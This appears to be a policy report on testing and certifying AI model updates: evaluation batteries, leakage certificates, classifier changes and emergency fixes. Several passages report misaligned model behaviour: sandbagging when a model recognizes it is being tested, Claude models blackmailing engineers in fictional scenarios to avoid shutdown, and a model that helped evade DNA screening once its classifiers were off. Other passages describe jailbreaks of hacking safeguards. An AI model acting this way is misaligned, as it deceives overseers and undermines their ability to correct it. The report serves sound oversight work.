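| Viral shell prediction | Biology | 40 attempts of up to 24 hours, each on its own GPU | Larger updates only |
| Expert tabletop exercise | Biology | 5 teams for 16 hours, plus graders | No |
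| ExploitBench | Hacking | 410 automated attempts | Yes |
| CoBench | AI research | Automated, with a model as grader | Yes |
| METR's review | AI research | 10 business days of access, a questionnaire and an interview | No |

Staff time costs more than tokens in these tests. Each of the eight RNA attempts is limited to a million tokens, so at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, they cost at most $320 in total. At least nine people took part in the tabletop exercise, which comes to about 144 hours of skilled work before grading began.

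Outside testers also need time. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The short battery can therefore include most of the automated tests. It can't replace the human exercises, which Anthropic relies on because it considers its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient for models of this class.

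### What developers rerun for a point release

Anthropic published five system cards for its Mythos and Opus models between June and November 2026. For Mythos 5.1, it repeated the automated biology tests, the expert sessions and the hacking suite, but not its older automated tests of AI research. For misalignment, it carried over the argument in its August risk report and listed what had changed. It took the same approach to misalignment for Mythos 5.2, so *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review, covers that part under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". Anthropic also reserves the right to skip expensive human studies for models that don't advance the frontier.

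OpenAI published the full system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, then shorter documents for smaller releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both report tests of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), hijacking by hidden instructions, false statements and alignment. The life-sciences version got more biological testing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests, as well as sections on hacking and AI self-improvement. Adding tests to match an update's declared purpose, as OpenAI did here, is sensible.

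Reusing a result from an earlier model also carries over any errors in that model's assessment. In July, Anthropic based its finding on Opus 5 partly on its "very low" rating of Fable 5's misalignment risk and on the fact that Opus 5 showed nothing new of concern. In August it raised its rating to "low", citing incidents during hacking evaluations. When a developer revises a baseline, it should reopen every finding that depends on it.

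Small gains can also accumulate unnoticed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and based its biology finding partly on the new model differing "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, which it had described as a modest gain over Mythos 5. Both statements may well be right. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. These steps average about 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from noise when the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. But ten such steps would add about 12.5 points, more than the width of that interval.

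### Tests that the models have outgrown

An alert line is useful only while models score below it. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology questions, where experts averaged 22.1%. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark for both. Unless an update severely degrades the model, the next version will be over these lines too, so every update will trigger a full assessment.

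The automated tests of AI research have the same problem. Anthropic dropped them for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

Developers then have to rely on judgment, which they can use to override the threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are real flaws, but if a developer can set a test aside after the model crosses the threshold, the test isn't working as an acceptance criterion.

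One response is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it can't be sure that its recent models can help with known biological weapons, but it treats them as if they can and applies the matching safeguards. The developer then no longer has to base decisions on the old tests and can concentrate on the next higher threshold.

The other reply is to write harder tests. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, which gives it a threshold to watch. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether each of 21 experiments from seven academics will support a hypothesis. The experiments are unpublished, so the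 model can't have read the answers. But with only 21 questions, a result near 50% would typically be off by about 11 points if OpenAI scored each answer as right or wrong.

The evidence on whether a model has reached the threshold of replacing rare experts is now mostly qualitative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, went along with weak questions and gave overoptimistic plans. Its finding on AI research depends above all on employees' extensive use of the model in their own work. Such use is probably better evidence than any benchmark, but it takes weeks to collect and doesn't provide a pass mark for the next update.

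### Getting the model's best work

A test measures what the testers managed to get out of a model. The effort they put into this is called elicitation. The most obvious obstacle is refusals, because a model that won't answer a question about viruses scores zero whether or not it knows the answer. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions trained without the refusals, but these differ slightly from the released model. Testers of Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic suspected that some scientific weaknesses were worse in that version, and said this modestly reduced its confidence in the result.

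Skilled testers also get different results from the same model. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic's science fellows found they needed their expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

Test results also depend on how much time and context the model gets. In one version of the RNA test, the model got eight graded reports from earlier attempts, a 24-hour limit and twice the tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure under these conditions, while its predecessors had stayed level or done worse on one of them. A battery with only the short version would not have shown this difference.

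Outside testers may not have the final model. METR (2026) made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using an early snapshot, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint "stated to be" the representative launch candidate, and SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI for that description.

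There is a good argument for using quick tests on small updates, since an update only has to be compared with its baseline. If the testers use the same prompts, tools and budget on both, they should miss about the same amount of capability in each, and the measured difference should still be right. The argument fails when an update changes how well the model uses the scaffold or makes it refuse more of the questions.

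### Models that recognize a test

A model that realizes someone is testing it may act more carefully than usual, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Anthropic looks for this awareness in a model's internal activity during its automated behavior audits. For Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

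OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Some of the new model's biology scores also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that the two are connected. He has no direct evidence of sandbagging, and noise could also explain such small drops.

The 43% comes from tests of behavior, so it doesn't show that models throw capability tests. But it's easy to work out what would happen if they did. Suppose a model recognizes 43% of the hacking tasks as tests and solves 30% of those, and solves 50% of the rest. Its expected score is

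*0.43 × 30 + 0.57 × 50 ≈ 41%*

The model's true ability is at the danger line, yet it would pass the 40% alert line about 35% of the time. If an update made the model better at recognizing when it is being tested, its score could fall even if its ability stayed the same or grew.

Anthropic reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside the company found no sandbagging. That is some reassurance, although the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at carrying out hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

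A developer could measure the effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without the cues that mark them as tests. If the model does better without the cues, the gap belongs in the margin.

### Safeguards that change on their own schedule

At its release, Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking results of any Anthropic model. Anthropic published no hacking results for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. Classifiers detect hacking requests to Fable 5.1 and, on most interfaces, pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the classifiers and on which model answers in Fable 5.1's place. If Anthropic changes either, the finding is out of date even if the weights stay the same.

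Such changes happen quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and revised the model's safeguards on AI development two days later, according to the system card's changelog. In August, the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Anthropic still barred work such as virology and toxicology, and blocking fewer harmless questions is an improvement. But the percentage alone can't show that the change was safe. If the classifiers blocked 1,000 requests a day before the change and 150 after it, the developer needs to know whether any of the 850 that now get through are dangerous.

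An update can also weaken one layer of protection while the other hides the loss. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers switched off, so that only the model's training could make it refuse. Earlier models had refused to help evade DNA screening under these conditions, but this one rarely did. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. A test of the finished product would have missed the problem because versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, and a capability test would have missed it because SecureBio saw no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities.

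An envelope therefore needs one test result for the model with its safeguards off and another for each safeguard. A change to a classifier should trigger a rerun of the safeguard tests, with limits on how many dangerous requests the classifier lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks. If the approval of the weights relied on that classifier, failing those tests should suspend the approval.

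### When to believe "no change"

An update that passes the test is more likely to be safe if it was unlikely to be dangerous in the first place. In the example of the 100 hacking tasks, suppose that one routine update in 50 puts a model on the danger line, while the other 49 leave it able to solve 35% of the tasks. With good elicitation, only about 1 in 2,300 of the updates that pass will be on the danger line. If the testers can get a model to solve only 40% of the tasks when an attacker could get it to solve 50%, the figure is about 1 in 90, which is little better than the 1 in 50 that the developer could have assumed without testing.

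A finding that an update has not increased dangerous capability is most credible for hacking, because software grades the tasks and current models still fail some of the hardest ones. The developer should test both the update and the last fully assessed model with safeguards off, the same tools and a realistic token budget. It should also check that the update hasn't made the model better at recognizing when it is being tested.

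For known biological weapons, the finding matters less than it seems to, because the developer already treats the model as dangerous and needs to know whether the safeguards still hold. The finding is weakest for novel weapons and automated AI research, where a short set of tests can detect a large jump in capability but can't rule out a small one. An envelope could still allow minor updates in those areas, but only for a limited time before the experts had to review the model again.

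## Showing that an update changed only what was declared

Capability tests cover a few named dangers, but most updates come with the broader claim that the developer changed one thing and left the rest of the model alone. A fine-tune might be meant to affect only answers about medicine, or only how the model sorts news stories. The FDA's change plans and Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act both rely on claims like this. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, November 2026) proposed a way to test them and tried it on 256 trained variants of six language models.

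### Counting changes outside the declared scope

Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update is meant to affect. This declaration can be a rule, such as "all medical questions", or a description that a fixed AI judge applies to each input. The developer then publishes a hash of the text, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same traffic and compares their decisions. *Leakage* is the share of inputs outside the declared scope on which the decision changes.

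A decision must be something a computer can compare. In the main experiments, it is the letter the model picks in a multiple-choice question. The test only compares two models' decisions, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers and can run it on ordinary traffic.

The developer has to publish the hash first. Otherwise it could look at which answers had changed and define the scope to include them, which would make leakage zero. A scope that covers everything would also make leakage zero, so the developer also has to report how much of the traffic the scope covers.

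Let *m* be the share of traffic inside the scope, *a* the share of decisions there that change, and *λ* the leakage. The share of all decisions that change is

*φ = m × a + (1 − m) × λ*

In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to file science and technology news under business. News classification was 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of those decisions, or 2.1% of all decisions. A rule limiting total change to 2% would therefore reject this update even if it changed nothing outside news classification. A 5% limit would accommodate that change, but would also allow an update that made none of the intended changes and altered 5.5% of all other decisions.

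### A test that the developer can check at any time

The developer has to estimate leakage from a sample. Suppose it compares the model before and after the update on *n* inputs outside the scope and finds no changes. If the true leakage were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. So a developer that decides in advance to test exactly 59 inputs, and sees no changes, can certify leakage below 5% with 95% confidence.

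In practice, people watch the results come in and stop testing when they look good, and every look is another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated a standard test, rechecked after every five inputs, on updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit. The test wrongly certified 33% of them, when the intended error rate was 5%.

Their own test allows for constant checking. For each possible leakage rate *p*, it compares how well the data fit *p* with how well they fit a blend of all possible rates. If *p* is the true rate, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with one dollar. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore rule out any rate whose ratio reaches 20, whenever that happens. After *t* inputs with no changes, the ratio is

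*M = 1 / [(t + 1) × (1 − p)ᵗ]*

To rule out 5%, the developer needs *M* to be at least 20, which means

*0.95ᵗ ≤ 0.05 / (t + 1)*

At 157 inputs the left side is 0.000318 and the right side is 0.000316, so the test just fails. At 158 the left side is 0.000302 and the right side is 0.000314, so the developer can certify the update. Being able to check the results at any time requires 99 extra inputs, which adds little work because nobody has to grade them.

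If the developer fixes the limit in advance, a sharper version of the test needs only about 70 inputs. For a 2% limit, the general test needs 451 inputs and the sharper one needs 172, and no valid method could average much below 149. A developer that plans to test four candidates and release the best must divide its 5% error allowance among them, which raises the number of inputs needed from 158 to 188.

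These figures assume that no decision changes, but real updates have a little leakage. With a 2% limit and true leakage of 1%, the general test needed a median of 2,340 inputs in simulation. With true leakage of 1.5%, the median was 10,350.

### What ordinary updates changed

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on narrow tasks, using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights and needs little compute.

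Only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and news updates were inside the declared scope. The medical update to Qwen changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of decisions on everything else. Since most of the traffic wasn't medical, two-thirds of its changes were outside the scope.

Leakage from the news update was 21.8%, partly because of how the training data ordered the answer options. "Science/Technology" was always option D and "Business" was always option C, so the model partly learned to prefer C to D on any subject. More than 80% of its changed decisions outside the scope moved to C, and none moved to D. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9%.

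Accuracy scores did not show most of this for the medical and legal updates. After the medical update, Qwen's accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its decisions there switched between right and wrong. About 4.4% went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Another 2.2% went from one wrong answer to another. Right answers that turn wrong are called negative flips, the subject of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

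Compressing a model to save money can have a similar effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that a compressed Llama 2 model flipped 74 of 1,170 answers on a science test, though its accuracy fell by only about one point.

Other developers' fine-tunes also had widespread effects. Usama and Qadir tested ten public ones, which changed 6–14% of decisions. One that adapted Llama to Russian changed 14.1% of the model's decisions on questions in English.

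Declaring the scope more carefully may not fix this. When the researchers asked a language model whether each input belonged to the update's stated subject, its answers predicted the changes outside the declared scope no better than chance. A short pilot run of the training usually predicted them well, but the developer would still have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic to reduce leakage to 5%.

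### Training the update to match the old model

Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the scope. KL divergence here measures how far the update moved the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. Across the 256 variants, the rank correlation between leakage and KL divergence was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

The researchers therefore tried controlling the divergence directly, which they call anchoring. During training, the model also sees unlabeled "anchor" prompts, and the training penalizes it for departing from the old model's probabilities on them:

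*total loss = task loss + β × average divergence on the anchor prompts*

A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its old behavior. The table shows the leakage of the same updates with and without anchoring, at *β* = 1.

| Update | Model | Share of changes in scope, ordinary training | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen 7B | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
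| Legal | Qwen 7B | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| News | Qwen 7B | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Medical | Llama 8B | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | Llama 8B | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News | Llama 8B | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary LoRA updates could be certified at 5%. With anchoring, all six could be certified after 200 to 1,750 inputs, though the Llama medical update needed a *β* of 10. Anchoring also worked on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, cutting the news update's leakage from 15.1% to 1.7%. It did worse on Mistral 7B, where no version passed reliably.

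More familiar remedies worked less well. The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for Qwen's news update, and the best still leaked 12.1%. Applying a quarter of the update cut leakage to 4.4%, but the share of science stories that moved to business rose by 36 points instead of 83.

Anchoring also reduced the intended gains. Qwen's accuracy on medical questions rose by 2.8 points with ordinary training and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with anchored training. Anchoring also removes good side effects, because the test counts every change outside the declared scope as leakage, even an improvement. An update that does almost nothing passes easily. On fresh test data, the researchers could not confirm any intended effect for three of the certified updates.

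Reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers was the exception. On the 7B and 8B models, it leaked only 0.8–2.0% on multiple-choice questions and passed without anchoring. That is encouraging because frontier developers use this kind of training heavily. But these models already solved about 90% of the problems, so they had little room to improve.

Certificates for successive updates can be added together. If each of four updates leaks at most 5%, the model has changed on at most 20% of traffic outside all four scopes. After 20 such updates, or 20 months for a developer that updates monthly, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Testing the latest version directly against the original gives a tighter limit. After four anchored updates to Qwen, adding up the certificates gave 12.0%, while a direct comparison gave 5.2%. The FDA's practice of testing against the original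 device therefore makes sense here too.

### Changes caused by re-batching alone

A model can give different answers to the same question even if nobody has updated it. Some of this variation is deliberate randomness, which a developer can switch off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and later work traced much of the rest to batching, which means processing several people's requests together.

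*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same model can answer the same prompt differently. A graphics chip splits long sums into parts, and it may split them differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first, then adding the result to 100, gives 101. Differences this small rarely matter unless two possible next words are almost tied. The model can then pick a different word, and the rest of its answer builds on that choice.

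*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing the number or version of the chips. The effects are worst in reasoning models, because an early difference can grow more over their long chains of thought.

Usama and Qadir measured how much this matters by rerunning each old model with a different batch size. The new batch size changed 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice decisions, just under 1% of Llama's, and 4.0–6.8% of their final answers to math problems. On 2,000 open-ended chat prompts, it changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's, according to an AI judge that the researchers didn't check against human judges.

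A developer can't certify a rate of change lower than the rate at which the old model's own answers to the same prompt differ. The certificates mostly carried over when the models wrote out their answers to multiple-choice questions, and five of the six anchored updates passed at a 5% limit. But no update passed on open-ended chat, even at 10%. Ordinary updates changed the substance of 40–51% of responses, and anchored ones changed 23–40%.

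The obvious remedy is to make the chips add numbers in the same order every time. Zhao and colleagues report that the usual method cuts the number of requests a server can handle by up to 74%, though their own method recovers much of the loss. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why companies mostly use repeatable serving for debugging and verification. A developer could still use it for a test of a few thousand inputs.

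It probably wouldn't be enough, though. In the chat experiment, the updated models ran in the same batches as the old one, yet even a tiny random change to the weights altered the substance of 23.2% of Qwen's responses and 27.6% of Llama's. Long answers are so sensitive that almost any update will change many of them. A more promising idea is to compare only the decision in each response, such as whether the model refused or which drug it recommended. Usama and Qadir also suggest certifying only the change beyond what a tiny random adjustment causes.

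### What a 5% certificate allows

A certificate limits how often decisions change, but it doesn't show whether the changes are harmful. It is also an average, so the changes could be concentrated in one area. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen to accept 400 false facts. With anchoring, leakage was 5.3%, which was close to passing. But the update had changed 89% of the answers to questions about closely related facts. Those questions made up 3.6% of the traffic.

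Rare and dangerous requests are an extreme case of this. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for help with a weapon, and an update makes the model comply with all of them. Leakage rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so the update passes. The developer would need to treat these requests as a separate group with a much stricter limit. To certify that fewer than 0.1% of refusals in the group have changed, it would need to test about 12,400 prompts and find no changes.

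The paper includes a small test of this kind on 720 unsafe prompts. The medical updates changed 1.4–2.1% of the decisions to refuse or comply, compared with 0.3–1.0% from re-batching. Some changes were toward refusing and some toward complying, and anchoring made no measurable difference. Emergent misalignment would be even harder to catch this way because it tends to appear in open-ended answers, for which nobody can yet issue a certificate.

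The experiments are also far from frontier practice. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, each update taught a single task with at most a few thousand examples, and the traffic was mostly multiple-choice benchmark questions in one format. The anchor prompts came from the same pool as the test questions, which favors anchoring. When the researchers anchored on some subjects and tested on others, seven of eight updates still passed at the stronger setting. They didn't test a change of format or shifts in real traffic over time.

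### Testing whether the answers got worse

Two other methods from 2026 test for harm, which requires someone to know the right answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the grading this takes. Two models that give the same answer to a question are equally accurate on it, so people need to grade only the questions where the models disagree. If the models disagree on less than 1% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, and showing this requires no grading.

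At that tolerance, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any graded answers. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 graded answers, compared with 2,906 if people graded a random sample. The largest language model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, and the method doesn't cover open-ended answers.

This method would probably have stopped Qwen's ordinary news update, which cut accuracy outside the scope by 10.5 points. It would probably have passed the medical update, because accuracy rose. That may be the right result, but some answers still went from right to wrong, and a lawyer who relied on one of them might disagree.

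In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) don't rely on averages. Tests must show that the new model is no worse than the old one, within a tolerance, on every "slice" of the traffic, such as a language or a type of customer. The FDA's bedside alarm has to meet the same kind of standard for sensitivity.

Many release processes use a weaker rule and ship an update unless a test detects harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly too harmful on one of 32 slices. The update passed the weaker rule in 99.7% of trials and the stricter rule in 2.6%. Small tests rarely detect harm, so a developer using the weaker rule can improve its chances of release by testing less.

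The stricter rule needs a lot of data. The researchers tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of three points and 35 to 37 examples per slice. Every update failed, including some that were more accurate on average. Under the general bound they used, the margin of error with *n* examples is

*√(2 × ln 20 / n)*

With 36 examples, that is 41 points. Reducing it to three points would take about 6,700 graded examples per slice, even if the new model did exactly as well as the old one. More efficient statistical methods would lower that number, but a developer with hundreds of slices would have the resources to test only the most important ones.

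When an update fails, Zhang and colleagues' procedure keeps the old model in service. An envelope should do the same when the evidence is too weak to decide, at least for most updates. Keeping the old model is a worse default when that model has a dangerous fault.

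## A faster route for safety fixes

Suppose a developer learns that a certain prompt gets its model to help with hacking, and that people are using the prompt 20 times a day. If the envelope requires a 30-day review of every change, the model will give that help about 600 more times before the fix arrives.

A slow route also gives the developer a reason to leave the flaw alone. The flawed version stays approved, while a repaired version has to go through tests that take staff time and may turn up other problems. The developer therefore has little reason to look for flaws. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* argues that updates that reduce risk shouldn't face the same hurdles as updates that transform what a model can do.

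The loss of access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed route for safety fixes. Anthropic released the model on June 9, and within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had got past its hacking safeguards. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored access on July 1 after adding one new classifier.

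### Fixes from quickest to slowest

The times below are rough estimates. They cover making the fix, and the tests can take longer.

| Fix | Time to make it | Evidence it needs | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limit | Minutes to hours | The block works, and any substitute model lacks the flaw | Immediate |
| Prompt rule | Hours | The reported cases now fail, and ordinary answers are no worse | Immediate |
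| Classifier update | Days to weeks | Block rate on new variants of the attack, and share of harmless requests blocked | Quick, if the developer keeps the old classifier |
| Refusal fine-tune | Days to weeks | Broad behavioral tests, dangerous capability tests and a leakage test | Quick, but any other gains in the same weights go too |
| Retraining | Months | Full assessment | Possible only while the old model still runs |

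The quickest fixes are also the least precise. An access limit can close accounts, switch off a tool or send a whole class of requests to a weaker model, which restricts harmless users as well as dangerous ones. A prompt rule is more precise, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

A classifier update doesn't change the main model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to worry about strange effects on unrelated answers. The developer can also check the block rate with relatively few tests. If the classifier stops all of 299 new attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that it blocks more than 99% of attempts like those.

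A refusal fine-tune changes the weights, so it needs the same broad tests as any other fine-tune. Retraining corrects the data or rewards that caused the fault. It may be the only way to remove a bad disposition, but it is too slow for an emergency.

A developer can use more than one of these, for example by blocking a whole subject today and replacing the block with a more precise classifier next month.

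### How developers patch deployed models

*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed treating jailbreaks roughly the way security teams treat new computer viruses. The developer watches for new ones and adapts its defenses after seeing a few examples. Because a few examples make a poor training set, the paper used a language model to generate many similar cases from each one observed, a technique it calls proliferation. The defense that worked best also improved most as more resources went into proliferation. By May 2025 Anthropic had included rapid response in its safeguards plan for its more dangerous models, alongside classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty.

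The fastest published fix was for two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI repaired them within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found the flaws in July 2025. They could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time.

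Biology safeguards took longer. From May to August 2025, the UK's AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product's software, change how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak (one that works across most dangerous requests in a subject) required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI also had access that real attackers lack, and account bans were switched off for its tests, so its results overstate what an outsider could have done.

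The June 2026 fix is the best-documented case of a classifier update made under pressure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in over 99% of cases, the new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

This may not have removed much danger. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. CNAS describes the severity as contested. If Anthropic is right, its users got a worse coding assistant with very little safety benefit, because the government wanted a fix and a classifier was the quickest one to build.

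Better classifiers can reduce refusals. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) lowered that to 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. On ten million requests a day, that is 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. They measured the new rate by running the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, and a developer can test an emergency fix the same way.

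Their design uses a classifier that needs little compute to screen every conversation, and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It takes about a fortieth of the compute of their single large classifier. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Robustness to inventive attackers takes far longer to measure than the block rate. In an earlier comparison, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system over 695,000 queries and 2 in a new one over 226,000. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, but if the two were equally robust, the new one would still look at least that much better about a quarter of the time. In a day, a developer can test whether its fix stops the known attack, but not how well the fix will hold up against new ones.

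### What a fix can break

A fix also needs a limit on wrongly refused requests, because a classifier that blocks everything has a perfect block rate. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This is reasonable for hacking and biology, but each emergency fix tends to widen the margin a little more, and nobody has an urgent reason to narrow it again.

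Refusal can also damage answers without the user noticing. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When they added a sentence implying that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give, because the model picked the wrong letter instead of declining. They traced this to a single "refusal" feature in the model's internal activity, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%.

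It may be fine to withhold an answer from someone who announces a harmful plan, but a nurse who mentions an overdose should get either the right answer or an open refusal. A fix that strengthens refusal could make wrong answers with no sign of refusal more common. The tests for a fix should therefore include harmless questions that sound dangerous, and count wrong answers as well as refusals.

### Fixes that work only on the reported cases

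A fix can also pass its own test without solving the underlying problem. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%.

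Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, and a dataset of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. But these models did not improve on separate audits of other kinds of misbehavior. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

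Training data that looked much less like the test worked better. The researchers trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. It did as well on the blackmail test as the model trained on 85 million tokens, and it scored best on the broader audit.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". His team at Anthropic found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models still misbehaved when a prompt asked for Python formatting.

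In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), however, AI agents devised short fine-tunes for ten problems such as deception and sycophancy, each taking about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The best fine-tunes still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, with little loss of general ability. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

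So a quick fine-tune can generalize. But these problems already had good public benchmarks for the agents to improve against, and a newly reported flaw usually has none. The effect of a fine-tune can also depend on the model's earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand.

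Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. This suggests that the developer should set aside test cases that differ in kind from the training examples and keep them from the people making the fix. If the fix improves the reported cases but not the others, the developer can keep it and still list the flaw as unresolved.

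### An emergency rule

An envelope could let a developer fix a serious flaw immediately, provided it tells the overseer and finishes the tests within a set number of days. If it doesn't, it would have to undo the change. The overseer would be the regulator or, if the developer wrote its own envelope, an outside reviewer.
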